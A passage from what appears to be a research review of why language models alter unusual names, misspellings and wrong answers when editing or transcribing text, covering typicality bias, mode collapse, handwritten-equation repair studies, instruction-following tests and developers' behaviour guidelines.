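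Wen and colleagues also asked the models to turn comma-separated measurements into a Python list, a task closer to everyday work, and the models again made many copying errors. Some of the measurements rose and fell in regular waves. If models struggle mainly with matching, they could be more likely to miscopy a table of near-identical readings than a single strange surname.

### Training on what people prefer

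After next-token training, developers turn a model into an assistant through further stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this. Developers may also add a stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check.

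People who compare answers tend to choose the one that reads as more familiar, even when both are equally correct. Zhang and colleagues (2025), not the team that tested copying, named this typicality bias. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) explain in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that more accurate training would not remove the problem, because a reward that matched the raters' judgments perfectly would still favour conventional answers.

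The size of the effect can be worked out in a simple case. Write π₀(y | x) for the model's probabilities before preference training, r(x, y) for the reward, and β for a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The ideal result of training is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Now suppose that the raters' taste for the familiar adds α log π₀(y | x) to the reward. Among answers that are otherwise equally good, this gives

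π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β).

Suppose α equals β, and the model used to write one of two equally good sentences twice as often as the other. It will now write that sentence four times as often as the other. In extreme cases this causes mode collapse, where a model keeps giving the same few answers although many others would be acceptable.

The implication for editing is less clear, because x includes the user's original text. If the model already gives "Jonson" the higher probability because the name appears in that text, the same sharpening makes the model more likely to keep it. So typicality bias predicts more conventional wording in free rewrites, where many versions are possible. It predicts changes to names in minimal edits only if raters judge the edited version without looking closely at the original. In that case, a letter to "Ms Johnson" would look fine to them, and the reward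 would not favor keeping the unusual spelling.

#### Does the drift begin with preference training?

If preference training taught models that predictable text is better, they might apply the same standard when they judge others' writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this in two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The model from each stage of training wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts and judged pairs of stories from the other family. The paper measured predictability by the average surprise per token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a separate model gives to each token.

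Post-training made the writing more predictable. Average surprise fell by 7 to 9.2 percent for OLMo-2's stories and by 24 to 25 percent for Zephyr's. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, post-training raised their estimated preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point. This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten prompts, and the preference could have grown by about five points for the pairs that differed most.

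This doesn't refute typicality bias, which is a claim about human raters. A model could learn predictable habits from their choices without learning to favour predictability when it judges text. The timing is a bigger problem for the theory, because almost all of the fall in surprise came during supervised fine-tuning, and the DPO that followed slightly reversed it. But those surprise scores came from a model outside the family. When Nik Khah and Bahreini scored the stories with each family's own fully trained model instead, the stories kept becoming more familiar during DPO. Preference training may therefore add a style particular to one model family even when it doesn't make the text more predictable in general.

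Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of a newer model, Olmo 3, through post-training. After every stage, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes, averaged over 15 tasks, as percentages of the model's diversity before post-training.

| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
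|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Both versions had the same kinds of training, but the Think version was trained on the reasoning of two other models and the Instruct version on a broader mix. The data therefore seem to matter at least as much as the method, though the comparison isn't clean because the Instruct version started from the Think version's fine-tuned model. The variety of wording held steady or rose while the variety of meaning fell. The results also apply more to rewriting than to correcting, because low diversity isn't a fault in a minimal edit, and an ideal corrector would make the same two repairs to the caterer's letter every time.

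Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's output, though. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same question match when both come from one model and when they come from two people. On survey questions, answers from three of four small models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's. On programming tasks, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the models toward the human level, whether they had started out more or less varied than people.

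The narrowing in Olmo 3 may come from its particular training examples. By the same logic, a model whose editing examples are mostly polished rewrites would learn to polish, even if no rater preferred familiar text.

#### Elias and the lighthouse

Names in machine-written fiction are an extreme case of mode collapse. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same first name 7.3 percent of the time on average. Telling a model to avoid the names it used most led it to repeat others instead, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. Turning on reasoning made no difference. The researchers cite typicality bias as a cause of such repetition but did not test this.

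The names don't fit the theory very well because they are not especially familiar. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write 20,000 stories. "Elias" appears in 26.5 percent of them, and is about 900 times as frequent per million words as in contemporary novels. It is also rare in ordinary web text. At least one of 11 recurring words, which include "Elias", "Mara", "Elara" and "lighthouse", appears in 88.3 percent of the stories.

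Hamilton and Mimno then searched the post-training data of Olmo 3, whose 7B model was one of the four. Only about 4 percent of the stories there contain any of the 11 words. The share was 3 percent in the fine-tuning data, 8 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data, so the later stages may have given these stories extra weight. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice, but they leave that question to future work.

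The fiction results show that what is typical for a model can be rare among people, although neither study tested editing, and inventing a name is different from keeping one that the user supplied. This fits the map of student essays in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, where the models' revisions ended up in a region with no human essays. If editing only pulled text toward average human prose, the revisions should have ended up among the students' own essays.

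### Which cause fits which change

The language prior best explains small swaps in which a similarly spelled but more common word replaces the original, such as "own" for "owl" or "Johnson" for "Jonson". It predicts that a random booking code should be safer than a surname one letter away from a common one, at least in models that copy random strings well. If the main problem were a weak token route, the booking code would be at greater risk, because concept heads can't copy it. Copying by concept fits changes that keep the meaning but not the exact wording, such as "reply" for "revert".

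Post-training is the more likely source of changes that go in the same direction throughout a text, whatever its subject. When van Nuenen asked models from three companies to improve personal stories, all of them removed contractions and added dashes. Typicality bias and the examples used in fine-tuning could both be part of the reason. Claude Haiku's reversal of a student's argument about self-driving cars doesn't fit any of these explanations well, since it changed the meaning and made the passage less coherent.

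For many edits, the causes can't be told apart. A model that turns "ain't never" into "have never" might be following its prior, copying the meaning without the form, or applying a style from post-training. The causes also depend on each other, because next-token training alone produces induction heads, and preference training starts from the probabilities that earlier stages produced.

An experiment with Olmo 3 could separate some of these causes, since its developers have published the model from each stage of training. Researchers could plant unusual details in a set of letters and have the model from each stage correct the same letters. If the model already changed "Jonson" before any post-training, next-token training would be enough to explain the error. If the change first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuning examples would be the most likely cause. But a model without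 post-training doesn't reliably follow an instruction like "correct this". Researchers would have to show it a few corrected letters first, and if every odd spelling in those letters was a mistake, they could themselves teach the model to change "Jonson".

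## Is an unusual detail misread or overridden?

When a user asks a model to correct a letter, the model must decide what counts as a mistake, so a changed surname may be a bad decision rather than a copying error. Exact transcription removes that decision. If an archive wants the exact text of a scanned page, every change is an error, even one that improves the page. Not every user wants an exact copy, and *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a model that reads text from images should correct misspellings or reproduce them.

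When a model works from an image, it can also introduce errors by misreading. Suppose a pupil writes 37 × 9 = 533 and the model types the last number as 333, which is the right answer. The model may have misread the 5 as a 3, or it may have recognized the 5 and overridden it with the expected digit. A sharper photograph would help prevent misreading but would do little to prevent overriding.

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Like other language models, they have a language prior, which is a tendency to favor likely words. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) programs identify characters from their shapes and have little or no such tendency.

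### Scrambled words on a clean page

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models and traditional OCR on FaithC4, a benchmark of 1,455 one-page documents of web text in English, Chinese and Korean. The researchers altered about 5 percent of the characters on each page and rendered the result in clean type, so every letter was legible. "Standard" might become "sdanartd" (inner letters shuffled), "stsndord" (similar-looking letters swapped in) or "xkpmewqi" (random letters).

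Fifteen systems transcribed the pages. The prompt for the general-purpose models asked for all the text and did not mention errors. The main score was the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I count the substituted, missing and extra words and N is the number of words on the page. The table shows how much scrambling raised this rate for seven of the systems in English, compared with unaltered pages.

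| System | Type | Rise in word error rate (points) | Share of errors on scrambled words that restored the original word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.13 | 0% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 0.17 | 0% |
| LightOnOCR-2 | Specialised for OCR | 1.40 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General | 1.94 | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 2.29 | 27.4% |
| olmOCR-2 | Specialised for OCR | 3.42 | 58.6% |
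| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 6.90 | 46.4% |

Across all three kinds of alteration, the English error rate rose by at most 0.7 points for traditional OCR, 3.4 points for vision-language models specialised in OCR and 6.9 points for general ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this order to the strength of each system's language prior, but they did not measure that strength. The groups also overlap a good deal. For example, Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, did about as well as Tesseract, a traditional OCR system.

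olmOCR-2 got about 4.8 percent of the scrambled words wrong. The 58.6 percent is a share of those errors, so the model restored the original word in roughly three cases out of 100. An earlier, shorter paper by Lee, Mohta and colleagues, also titled *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, used the same kind of percentage to compare two sizes of Qwen3-VL. On scientific papers with scrambled words, word-level accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the small version and by 6.5 points for the large one. But the large version restored the original word in 69 percent of its errors, compared with 54 percent for the small one, so a larger share of its errors looked like correct words.

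Scrambling also seemed to cause errors in intact words. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on those words rose from 0.4 to 2.9 percent. This figure may be unreliable because the procedure that matches output to original may have assigned some errors to the wrong words. By the same count, the model got only 4 percent of the scrambled words wrong, but when the researchers asked it to read one highlighted scrambled word at a time, it failed on 31 percent. If that higher rate also held for whole pages, the scrambled words alone would explain about two-thirds of the rise in the word error rate.

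The highlighted words came from an experiment on where rewriting starts inside the model. Lee and colleagues picked one word in each of 500 documents and compared the model's internal state for the intact word with its state for each altered version. The states were almost identical through the first third of the 36 layers and then diverged. By the last layer, average similarity to the intact word's state was 0.60 for scrambled words and 0.32 for random letters, where 1 means identical direction. The model restored 4.9 percent of the scrambled words and none of the random strings. Of the 20 scrambled words it restored, 19 were in the quarter whose internal states differed least from those of the intact words.

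In several layers, the model also paid more attention to an altered word than to an intact one, about twice as much at the peak. Lee and colleagues conclude that the rewriting is not caused by a failure to detect the alteration. They may be right, but the similarity result is weaker evidence than it appears. The last layer determines the model's output, so a state there that is close to the one for "standard" may simply mean that the model is about to write "standard".

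Word length also affected how often the model restored scrambled words. It restored between 8 and 10 percent of those with four to six letters, and none with eight or more. A six-letter name like Jonson falls in the range where the model restored some words, though the experiment did not analyse names separately.

Traditional OCR looks less attractive on real documents. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, used 175 pages, mostly typewritten, from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship, scanned from damaged microfilm. On the median page, the general model Qwen 3.6 got 1.7 percent of the characters wrong. The traditional programs docTR and Tesseract, which did so well on FaithC4, got 5.7 and 11.9 percent wrong. (Qwen's average was far worse than its median, at 11.2 percent, because it failed badly on a few pages.)

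The prompt asked Qwen to keep the original spelling, dates and numbers, but it still corrected the misspelling "avejas" while leaving "permamentes" alone. "Avejas" is one letter away from both "abejas" (bees) and "ovejas" (sheep), so correcting it involves guessing which word the writer meant. DocTR seemed to copy spelling mistakes unchanged, but it added reading errors. An archivist who chose it to avoid silent corrections would have more wrong characters to deal with.

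### Counting the corrections that chance would produce

On damaged pages, an overridden letter is hard to tell from a misread one. Arithmetic gives more control, because a false equation has a known true version. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, composed equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from recorded pen strokes, so they knew exactly which digits were in each image. Each false equation differs from a true one in a single digit, and transcribing it as the true equation counts as a repair.

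A raw count of repairs is weak evidence that a model overrides what it reads, since a model that often misreads 5 as 3 will sometimes produce the true equation by accident. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers replaced the operator in each equation with a hand-drawn triangle. The digits no longer formed a calculation, so any misreading had to come from the handwriting. From these readings they estimated C[w, v], the probability that a given model reads a written digit w as v.

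Now take a misreading of a false equation that keeps the operator and the number of digits. Let wᵢ be the written digits and tᵢ the digits of the true equation. The probability that this misreading is a repair by pure chance is

q = ∏ C[wᵢ, tᵢ] / (1 − ∏ C[wᵢ, wᵢ]).

The numerator of q is the probability of reading the true equation, and the denominator is the probability of getting at least one digit wrong. Suppose a model reads a 5 correctly 95 percent of the time and as a 3 two percent of the time, and reads every other digit correctly 99 percent of the time. For 37 × 9 = 533, where the true product is 333, q is about 0.019 / 0.097, or 0.2. Among ten such misreadings, chance would produce about two repairs. The expected number of repairs, E, is the sum of q over all the misreadings, and O is the number observed. If the model made eight repairs in those ten misreadings, O/E would be about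 4.

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama adopted this comparison after an earlier test had failed, so they count only one later repetition as fully confirmatory. That repetition used 300 new pairs of equations in the handwriting of 105 people, and they fixed the criterion before collecting any readings. The criterion required a model to have a 95 percent interval for O/E entirely above 2 and a statistically significant excess of repairs.

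Nine of the ten open models met the criterion, making 6.6 to 19.5 times as many repairs as chance predicted. The exception, GLM-4.6V-Flash, made 8 repairs, when chance predicted 3.8. Together the ten models made 431 repairs, when chance predicted about 42. Repairs were fairly rare, occurring in 0.9 to 8.0 percent of the readings of false equations. When the researchers simulated scanning damage, only seven models met the criterion, one fewer than their plan required, so the evidence is strongest for clean images.

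OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also met the criterion, with 31 repairs against 4.0 expected, but its transcriptions were unstable, and only a third of its readings of true equations had the form of a simple equation. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 repairs against 2.9 expected, too few to be conclusive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers added after seeing the other results, made 11 repairs against 1.6 expected. It met the criterion, but the lower end of its interval, 2.1, was only just above the threshold. For Sol and Opus, only about one reading in 90 was a repair.

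### The same digit in two equations

An excess of repairs suggests overriding, but it doesn't show that the model had read the written digit correctly. To test this, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama put a pixel-identical handwritten digit at the end of two equations. Only the numbers before the equals sign differed, and in one of the two images they made the written digit wrong.

All ten open models wrote that other digit more often when it fitted the calculation, by 2.1 to 29.1 percentage points. When they were asked only which digit came last, the difference shrank to between 0 and 4.4 points. The researchers had set the criterion for this test in advance too. They chose the alternative digit that the models most often confused with the written one, which makes a switch easier. In a post hoc check with a randomly chosen alternative, the effect was about two-thirds as large and remained above zero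 for nine models.

In another post hoc test, models had to give the last digit and the whole equation in one reply. In up to 13.7 percent of replies to the misleading image, a model named the written digit correctly and then put the other digit in the equation. The opposite mismatch occurred in at most 1.4 percent.

A simple classifier recovered the written digit from the internal image data of two Qwen models in 99 percent of the misleading images, although the models' transcriptions contained it in only 80 and 57 percent of readings. In a post hoc test, the researchers stopped seven models from attending to the numbers before the equals sign, and the effect fell in all seven. On the 300 new pairs of equations, the same intervention clearly lowered O/E in only one of the seven.

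A model might reasonably use the arithmetic to decide whether an unclear digit is a 3 or a 5, just as people use the rest of a word to make out a smudged letter. If that explained the repairs, they would fall mainly on unclear digits. But 218 of the 431 repairs, about half, fell on digits that the same model had read correctly in all three attempts when it saw them without the operator and equals sign. This count is also post hoc, and Kawakatsu and Ishiyama can't rule out that a model weighs a digit's appearance against the arithmetic only while it writes out the equation. Even so, misreading alone would not easily explain these results.

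### Corrected homework

Teachers have begun to use such models to transcribe and mark mathematics, and each repair turns a wrong answer into one a marker would accept. If a fifth of the answers were wrong, then at the repair rates on the new equations, between 2 and 16 of every 1,000 answers would be wrongly marked correct.

Longer solutions seem to make the problem worse. In *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025) had 43 people copy out 2,244 solutions to school problems by hand and photograph them. Most of the solutions contain a planted error, such as a miscalculation. In *When VLMs 'Fix' Students*, Seong, Liermann and colleagues (2026) identified over-correction, in which a model corrects a mistake that a teacher needs to see, as a critical failure in transcribing this kind of handwritten work.

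Kawakatsu and Ishiyama selected 232 solutions from the same collection whose planted error was one wrong whole number after an equals sign. The ten open models wrote the correct number instead in 7 to 32 percent of readings. The researchers' planned estimate of chance for this test proved unusable, and they had no correct versions in the same handwriting from which to work out each model's digit confusions. In a simpler post hoc comparison, the correct number replaced the written one 1,040 times, while a control number equally far from the written one replaced it three times. Misreading alone would hardly produce such a gap.

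The people who copied out those solutions were not making their own mistakes, but *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) describes a similar pattern in drawings by real students. One student drew 12 squares to represent cups of paint, and a model that was asked how many squares there were answered 9, the number in a correct drawing. The paper suggests, based on wrong answers that the researchers examined by hand, that models assume by default that the work contains no errors.

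### Asking for an exact copy

An instruction to preserve the text helps only partly with transcription. Lee and colleagues warned two small Qwen models that a page might contain typos or scrambled words and told them not to correct anything. Without the instruction, scrambling raised the error rate by 2.04 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and 1.48 for Qwen3.5-4B. With it, the increases were 1.07 and 1.04 points. But the instruction also led both models to make slightly more errors on clean pages. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those pages rose from 0.29 to 0.66 percent, which offsets more than a third of the improvement.

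Kawakatsu and Ishiyama added a sentence to the prompt asking for exactly what was written, even if the equation was wrong. Repairs fell in all ten models, but by very different amounts. The repair rate fell from 6.8 percent to zero in Gemma-4-12B, but only from 8.0 to 6.2 percent in Qwen3.5-4B. Six of the models still met the criterion for excess repairs. Two lost more than five percentage points of accuracy on true equations.

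Showing the models each symbol separately removed much more of the problem, because a lone digit has no arithmetic around it to prompt a repair. But it also lowered their accuracy at reading true equations by 24 to 85 points, because that same context helps them read poor handwriting.

### When the text is typed

The most relevant result for people who paste text into a chat window is a control in the arithmetic study. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama gave the ten open models the same 300 pairs of equations as typed text and asked for an exact copy. No model repaired more than 0.7 percent of the false equations, and five repaired none. The test was post hoc, and its prompt differed from the one used with the images. But that difference can't explain the whole gap, since some models still repaired several percent of the handwritten equations when told to transcribe them exactly.

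So these models have no general tendency to correct false arithmetic when they copy it. That agrees with McCoy and colleagues' account of the language prior, since a typed 5 is almost unambiguous. The rates from handwriting and scrambled print are therefore a poor guide to how often a model will change a typed name or figure.

Models can make copying errors even when the text is typed. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to copy typed two-symbol strings, and it still failed to copy such strings. But repetition seems to cause those errors, and one odd surname in a letter doesn't have that repetition.

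The more important difference between editing and copying is that a caterer who asks for corrections wants the model to change some of the text. The model can read "Jonson" as clearly as "recieved", so if it changes both, poor legibility can't be the reason. It may have taken the name for a typo, or it may have slipped while rewriting the letter. The 0.7 percent figure applies to models told to copy, and the rate could be much higher for models told to look for mistakes.

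The wording of a request can affect the answer even when the text is typed and no character is in doubt. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also gave the models false equations as typed text and asked what number the student had written as the answer. Seven of the ten models gave the correct result instead of the written one in at most 1.2 percent of answers, but Qwen3.8-27B did so in 19.3 percent and Molmo2-O-7B in 29.6 percent. Some models may have taken the question as a request to calculate, because several also gave a "written" answer when the researchers had erased it from the image. In a post hoc test with images, asking Gemma-4-12B to copy the number even if it was wrong reduced such answers from 8.2 percent to none. An editing request such as "Please correct this" is more open to interpretation than either of these prompts.

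## How can a model tell a mistake from a choice?

A model that gets the caterer's letter as typed text is very unlikely to misread "Jonson", but it still has to judge whether the caterer meant to type it. Engineers call this a noisy channel problem. The writer has a word in mind, something such as hurried typing may alter it, and the reader sees only the result. Spelling correctors have long worked backwards from that result to the word the writer most likely meant.

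With Bayes' rule, which McCoy and colleagues used to predict what a model will write, a careful reader can work out the odds that "Jonson" is a slip:

odds of a slip = [P(Johnson) / P(Jonson)] × P(types "Jonson" | means Johnson).

Strictly, the right-hand side should also be divided by the chance that someone who means Jonson types it correctly, but that chance is close to 1.

### One Jonson or four

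Suppose, for illustration, that Johnson is 1,000 times more common than Jonson, and that people typing "Johnson" drop the h once in 200 times. A single "Jonson" is then five times as likely to be a typo as the intended name (1,000 × 1/200 = 5). If Johnson were only 200 times as common, the two would be equally likely.

If the letter is longer and has "Jonson" four times, the caterer would have had to drop the same h each time for the name to be wrong. Assuming slips are independent, the odds that it is wrong are 1,000 × (1/200)⁴, or about 1 to 1.6 million. Even two occurrences make it 40 to 1 that the name is right. The caterer seems to be a careless typist, with two plain errors in 30 words, so 1 in 50 may be a fairer slip rate. That raises the odds of a slip to 20 to 1 for a single "Jonson", but with four of them it is still 6,250 to 1 that the name is right.

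If the letter has "Jonson" three times and "Johnson" once, "Johnson" is probably the mistake, even though it is the more common spelling. If people who mean "Jonson" also type an extra h once in 200 times, the odds are 40 to 1 that the client is Ms Jonson, and a good corrector would change "Johnson" to "Jonson".

Repetition can rule out a typing slip but not a false belief, because the repeated spellings aren't independent. A caterer who misheard a name on the phone will misspell it every time. If 1 in 500 people who write to a Johnson believe that the name is Jonson, the odds of a mistake never fall below 2 to 1, however often the name appears. Someone who writes "recieved" four times also believes the spelling is right. A dictionary settles the matter for an ordinary word, because almost nobody intends to misspell it. For a surname, the best source is Ms Jonson herself, followed by her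 email signature.

A name's rarity is only the starting point for this calculation, and consistency, context or an instruction can easily outweigh it. If the caterer mentions having checked all the names against the booking system, the chance of an uncorrected slip might fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000, and then the odds are 20 to 1 that a single "Jonson" is right. If her signature appears later in the conversation, how common each surname is hardly matters.

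### The harder reading

Editors of ancient texts sometimes treat a word's strangeness as evidence that it is original. They usually work from conflicting copies, without the original, and one of their oldest rules is to prefer the harder reading (*lectio difficilior potior*). In Mark 1:2, important early manuscripts introduce a quotation with "in Isaiah the prophet", although part of it comes from Malachi. Many later manuscripts have "in the prophets", which is accurate. Modern editors generally print "in Isaiah the prophet" because a scribe who knew the Bible had good reason to correct the attribution, and hardly any scribe would have introduced the mistake.

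The arithmetic is the same as for Jonson, but the channel is different because scribes tended to replace rare words with common ones, while typists' slips mostly turn common words into rare strings. Suppose that, before we look at the manuscripts, an easy reading is 1,000 times likelier than a hard one, and that scribes replace the hard reading with the easy one once in 20 times but do the reverse only once in 100,000. When two copies disagree, the odds in favor of the harder reading are 1/1,000 × 100,000/20, or 5 to 1. Critics make an exception for readings that are nonsense, since tired scribes also made slips.

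A model shouldn't apply the rule of preferring the harder reading to a first draft, where "recieved" is the harder reading but is wrong. The rule fits better when there are two versions and one has already been through a language model. If the caterer's saved draft has "Jonson" and the polished copy has "Johnson", the draft is more reliable, because models tend to replace atypical wording with typical wording.

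### Which signals do models use?

A human editor would check whether the odd form repeats, is in quotation marks, is followed by "sic", or has a capital letter marking it as a name. The editor would also consider the text's genre, what the client asked for, and what the client has said elsewhere. The evidence that models use these signals is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the user's instruction. In experiments by van Nuenen and by Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, requests to preserve the author's voice or to copy exactly reduced unwanted changes but rarely eliminated them.

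Models also use the surrounding text, as their "repairs" of handwritten equations showed. This context can also help them read an odd spelling correctly. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on nine kinds of linguistic judgment. In one task, models decided which noun a Middle English spelling stood for. "Loues", for example, could be a form of "loaf" or "love". The best runs were right more than 99 percent of the time, while two human annotators scored 93 and 99 percent. The models also received each text's genre, dialect and date, but the paper reports no results without those details, so it isn't clear how much the genre helped.

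The evidence on quotation marks is little more than an anecdote. When GPT-5 mini corrected the grammar of one student essay, it kept both quotations word for word while changing much of the rest. Both Abdulhai and colleagues and van Nuenen varied their instructions, not the marks around a word, so their results can't show what "sic", a capital or a repeated spelling contributes. It would be surprising if a current model ignored "Jonson [sic]", which is nearly an instruction to keep the spelling. Capitals are a weaker signal, because advertisers and seventeenth-century printers capitalised many words that weren't names. Researchers could measure these effects fairly easily by giving a model the same letters with and without each mark and counting how many names it changes.

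### Mistakes made to order

If the instruction is the signal that models use best, it matters how well they follow one that goes against their training. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested this. People who write example answers for fine-tuning nearly always make them correct, tidy and well formatted, and the researchers suspected that this leaves models with a "cognitive inertia". They listed the usual habits in such answers and reversed them to get eight kinds of request. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more in the same style, and experts reviewed the results. The final set has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Other language models marked the answers and agreed with human-verified scores 98 percent of the time.

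| Category | What the model has to do | Lowest and highest English scores among 22 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Notice that a question is faulty, e.g. that no option is right | 6–66 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Write text with a set number of typos or errors | 14–88 |
| Code without comments | Leave out the usual explanations | 62–86 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten tips without a list or paragraph breaks | 16–73 |
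| Deliberately incorrect answers | Get exactly five of ten easy questions wrong | 0–94 |
| Instructional induction | Answer a simple question dressed up as a classic problem | 38–71 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Follow only the last of several changing requests | 40–85 |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a text that contains a false statement | 46–85 |

On textual flaws, OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent in English, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 both scored 84. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, scored 45. The reasoning version of Alibaba's large Qwen3 model scored 57 percent and the non-reasoning version 36. The gap was wider for a smaller Qwen3 model, at 47 and 14 percent. This category has only 43 English questions, so a difference of a few points means little.

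Low scores don't always mean that a model was reluctant to make mistakes. One question asks for three sentences with one, two and three typos. Claude Opus 4 put four in the last sentence ("colur", "chosn", "naturaly" and "safty"), which looks more like a failure to count than reluctance. Another question gives the model a passage and asks it to misspell six listed adjectives and change nothing else. The open model GPT-OSS-120B misspelled only one of the six, as "reculsive", but it did follow the instruction to leave the other words alone.

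Writing a flaw on request is also easier than recognising one that a user wants to keep. A user who requests a flaw states the intention, whereas the caterer never mentions that "Kwik" is deliberate. The last category in the table is closer to editing. One of its questions includes a passage that names H.G. Wells as the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles* and an instruction not to correct anything, so the right answer is Wells. Claude Opus 4 had the best English score in this category, 85 percent, but the category also contains unrelated tasks, such as adding a "b" to the end of every word.

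The models in *Inverse IFEval* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced the leaders, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. Even then, the task seemed within reach. When the researchers counted only the best of 32 answers from each model, four of five models scored close to 90 percent or higher. A model that can follow such a request in one answer out of 32 has the ability but doesn't use it reliably.

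### Iuppyter and Rule 7

Tichý and colleagues later tested newer models on nine tasks, one of which was to modernise the spelling of 15 English texts from 1500 to 1650, including sermons, letters and literary works. The task covered spelling but not grammar, so "fallynge" had to become "falling" but "hath" had to stay. The models also had to avoid replacing obsolete words with modern ones and, under Rule 7, leave proper names as they were.

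Of the 7,489 words and other tokens, 5,548 needed no change, so a program that changed nothing would score 74 percent. Most models scored above 97 percent, and the best, GLM-5.2, reached just under 98. These models were therefore good at deciding when to leave a word alone, in a text where about a quarter of the words look like misspellings to a modern reader.

GLM-5.2 still broke Rule 7 repeatedly, for example by changing "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter". The researchers call this a recurring problem but give no count, and names can account for only part of the roughly 150 tokens on which the model disagreed with the human version. In noisy-channel terms, the model correctly inferred what the printer meant, since "Jupiter" is the modern form of the name, but it failed to act on the separate fact that the user didn't want the modern form. A corrector needs to infer the intended word and also follow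 the user's preference about its form, and a better estimate of what "Jonson" probably stands for would not help it follow that preference.

The model was sometimes more faithful to the text than the human annotator. In one text, the annotator changed "oft" to "often". The model kept "oft", and the scoring counted this as an error, even though "oft" is a word. Something similar happened in a task on English prepositions used by Spanish speakers. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, agreed with the annotator 94 percent of the time, and many of the disagreements arose because it was more lenient. For example, it accepted "buy something in McDonald's". Some of the annotator's corrections only reflected regional differences or personal taste, but the model also missed a real error when it accepted "go in a pub".

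These results suggest that overcorrection isn't inevitable, but the setting was favourable. The models judged one marked word per request, in context, and did not have to write out the rest of the text. A model asked to correct a letter usually has to decide about every word while also writing out the whole letter.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), most of which Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith wrote. It says Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". In an example close to the caterer's case, a user who asks for better flow in an essay "likely doesn't want radical changes", so substantive edits to the content would go too far.

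In another example, from programming, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one a user asked about, but it need not fix them. By analogy, Claude would correct "recieved" and mention that "a complaint from 217 guests" is ambiguous, without choosing a meaning on the caterer's behalf. Claude should also ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but the same source lists asking more questions than a simple task requires as an annoying habit.

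OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. On misunderstandings, the *Model Spec* (2025) advised models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask "as appropriate". OpenAI has since revised the document, and published the current version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

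*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns of two opposite faults. A model that follows instructions "only literally" is least useful when the user hasn't foreseen everything, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces the user's judgment with its own. A model that changes "ain't never" to "have never" because it assumes the caterer would prefer it commits a small version of the second fault. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what the user intends. Under that guidance, a "Jonson" in last week's chat would count as evidence, though by Mowshowitz's summary such context should not override the details of the request.

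This guidance leaves most decisions about individual words to the model. Askell and Carlsmith defend that approach in general terms. They write that rules are more predictable but often fail in situations nobody anticipated, and that they make most sense where errors have serious consequences. Surnames seem a good candidate for a rule by that standard, since "never change a name" is easy to state and a wrong name is embarrassing. Some researchers in grammatical error correction go further and give the model a list of permitted corrections. Models can break such rules too, as Rule 7 shows.

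It is hard to say how well the general guidance works for editing. OpenAI reports overall compliance with its Model Spec of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover everything from tone to safety, so a model's score could rise without the model getting better at leaving surnames unchanged.

### When the evidence runs out

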